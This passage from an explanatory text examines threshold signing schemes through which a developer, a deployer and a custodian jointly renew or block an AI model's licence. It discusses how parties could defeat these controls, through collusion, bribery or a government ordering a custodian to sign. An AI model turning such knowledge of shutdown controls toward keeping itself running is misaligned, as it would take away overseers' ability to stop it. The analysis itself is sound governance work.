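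Sharing a decryption key this way controls only its first use. Once two parties have reassembled the key on the hospital's ordinary computer, the hospital can keep it. The parties could combine the shares inside a trusted execution environment, but they would then depend on the hardware again.

A shared signing key suits continuing conditions better. In threshold signing, each party uses its share of the key to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature without anyone assembling the key. If the hospital needs a new licence each month, enough of the parties have to agree each month to sign it.

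#### Who can stop the model

| Signatures needed | Who can renew the licence | Who can prevent renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Any party, including the hospital alone | Only all three together |
| 2 of 3 | Any two parties | Any two parties |
| 3 of 3 | Only all three together | Any one party |

If a licence needs m of n possible signatures, it takes n − m + 1 refusals to stop the model. If it needs all three signatures, the developer keeps its full power to cut the hospital off, and the custodian gains the same power. If it needs two, the custodian decides whenever the developer and the hospital disagree. The developer can no longer cut the hospital off during a fee dispute unless the custodian agrees, and the hospital can't renew the licence alone after a breach.

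The custodian still needs evidence, because holding a share of the key doesn't let it check a developer's claim that the personnel department has been using the model. The custodian could send an auditor who reports only to it and tells the developer nothing about the hospital's prompts. Without evidence, the custodian has to trust one side, and if it fears blame for helping a violator, it may refuse to sign whenever the developer alleges a violation. An innocent hospital would then lose its model even though the scheme worked as designed.

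Shared control can also block legitimate use by accident. Suppose each party independently has a 1 per cent chance of being unable to sign when a monthly renewal is due. If all three must sign, about 3 per cent of renewals fail, or roughly one every three years. If any two are enough, only about 0.03 per cent fail, so a two-of-three scheme is more reliable than a single signer as long as nobody deliberately refuses. If the developer refuses, the hospital needs the custodian's signature every time, and the failure rate rises to at least 1 per cent.

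Parties who should check one another may also collude. If the hospital bribes the custodian, the two can sign licences indefinitely. Adding more parties makes bribery harder, but more people must then understand the dispute and answer on time. Under Gomes's proposal, described earlier, several parties would have to approve a shutdown instead of a renewal, so the model would keep running if they disagreed.

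A government deployer has more power over the other parties than a hospital does. If the custodian is a company in the ministry's own country, the government may be able to order it to sign, and in a two-of-three scheme the developer's refusal would then have no effect. A foreign custodian would be harder to command, but few defence ministries would let a foreign company help decide whether their systems keep running. A domestic court would be more independent of the ministry than a domestic company, but a case can last much longer than a monthly licence, so the court would first have to decide whether the model should keep running during the case.
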